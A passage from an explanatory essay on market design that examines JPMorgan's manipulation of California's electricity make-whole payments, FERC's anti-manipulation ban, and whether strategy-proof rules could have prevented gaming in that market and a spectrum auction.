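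A bidder can't escape a ban like this by finding a variant that nobody has named, as it could with an ordinary prohibition. But someone still has to decide what counts as manipulation and then detect it. A company that could gain $125 million and would pay $410 million if caught is deterred only if it thinks the chance of being caught is at least 30 per cent. JPMorgan knew about the ban and went on using such strategies for more than 350 days.

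Honest companies may also be unsure what is allowed. Calpine, another power company, asked FERC in 2011 to confirm that registering high costs, which the rules permitted, wouldn't count as a sign of improper bidding. FERC declined to address the question in that proceeding.

FERC's order cites phone calls, spreadsheets and a presentation to executives about the make-whole revenue as evidence of intent. Regulators would find less evidence of this kind if the bidders were learning programs like those of Banchio and Skrzypacz, which converged on low bids without any plan to collude. Because JPMorgan settled, no court decided whether FERC's reading of the ban was right in this case.

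### Were these fair tests?

People who favour redesigning payoffs can reply that neither market was strategy-proof, meaning that honesty wasn't a participant's best response. In the spectrum sale, a company could gain by asking for one licence when it wanted two. In California, a plant's own bid determined its make-whole payment, so bidding higher could increase the payment. The strongest claim for redesigned payoffs is that agents stop looking for loopholes once honesty is their best response, so that claim doesn't cover either market.

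The reply is correct, and one of the Californian rule changes supports it. Under the June 2011 limit, a plant manually ordered to provide its standby services was paid the higher of the market price and a default bid based on its costs. Bidding $999 no longer raised that payment. As in the second-price auction, the rule works whatever the plant bids, without describing a forbidden pattern. The March 2011 change, by contrast, corrected one error in the formula but still let plants set their own guarantee.

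But the better rule applied only to some payments, and JPMorgan moved to others. The operator had to widen the limit in 2012, as FERC's *Order Accepting Tariff Revisions and Ordering a Non-Public Formal Investigation* (2012) records. FERC's *Order Denying Rehearing* (2013) explains that before that change, some of the leftover energy from a manual order had earned the plant's full asking price even when the limit applied to the order itself.

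FERC also worried that the operator relied too much on manual orders. According to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Gives CAISO More Authority to Reduce Payments Associated with Exceptional Dispatch* (2012), FERC warned that these orders were meant for genuine emergencies and could push market prices artificially low. It gave the operator a year to report on how it was reducing their use.

The operator might have avoided some of these rounds by redesigning the whole guarantee. In 2011 Calpine wanted separate make-whole calculations for the two days, and the utility PG&E asked for a comprehensive solution. The operator replied that there was no evidence of a fundamental flaw. Two years later it made a broader change when, according to Troutman Energy Report, FERC let it cut the maximum guarantee from 200 to 150 per cent of a plant's estimated cost. For a unit that cost $4,100 an hour to run,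 this reduced the most it could gain from the guarantee from $4,100 to $2,050 an hour, regardless of the strategy used to get it scheduled.

No strategy-proof alternative was readily available for either market as a whole. The VCG mechanism would have been unmanageable with 1,479 licences, and bidders can exploit it by colluding or using false names. In electricity, the operator has to estimate plants' costs to stop them from setting their own guarantee. If the estimate is too low, a plant may lose money when the operator calls on it, and if it is too high, the plant gains from running when it isn't needed. With their reply, the defenders therefore keep their strongest claim only for markets much simpler than these.

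The rules also have to account for new kinds of participants. California's make-whole payments were designed largely around plants that burn fuel, but the state now has many large batteries, which both buy and sell power. RTO Insider's *FERC Approves CAISO Energy Storage Bid Cost Recovery Changes* (2025) reports another revision of the same guarantee, this time to limit battery owners' ability to use it to collect excessive payments.
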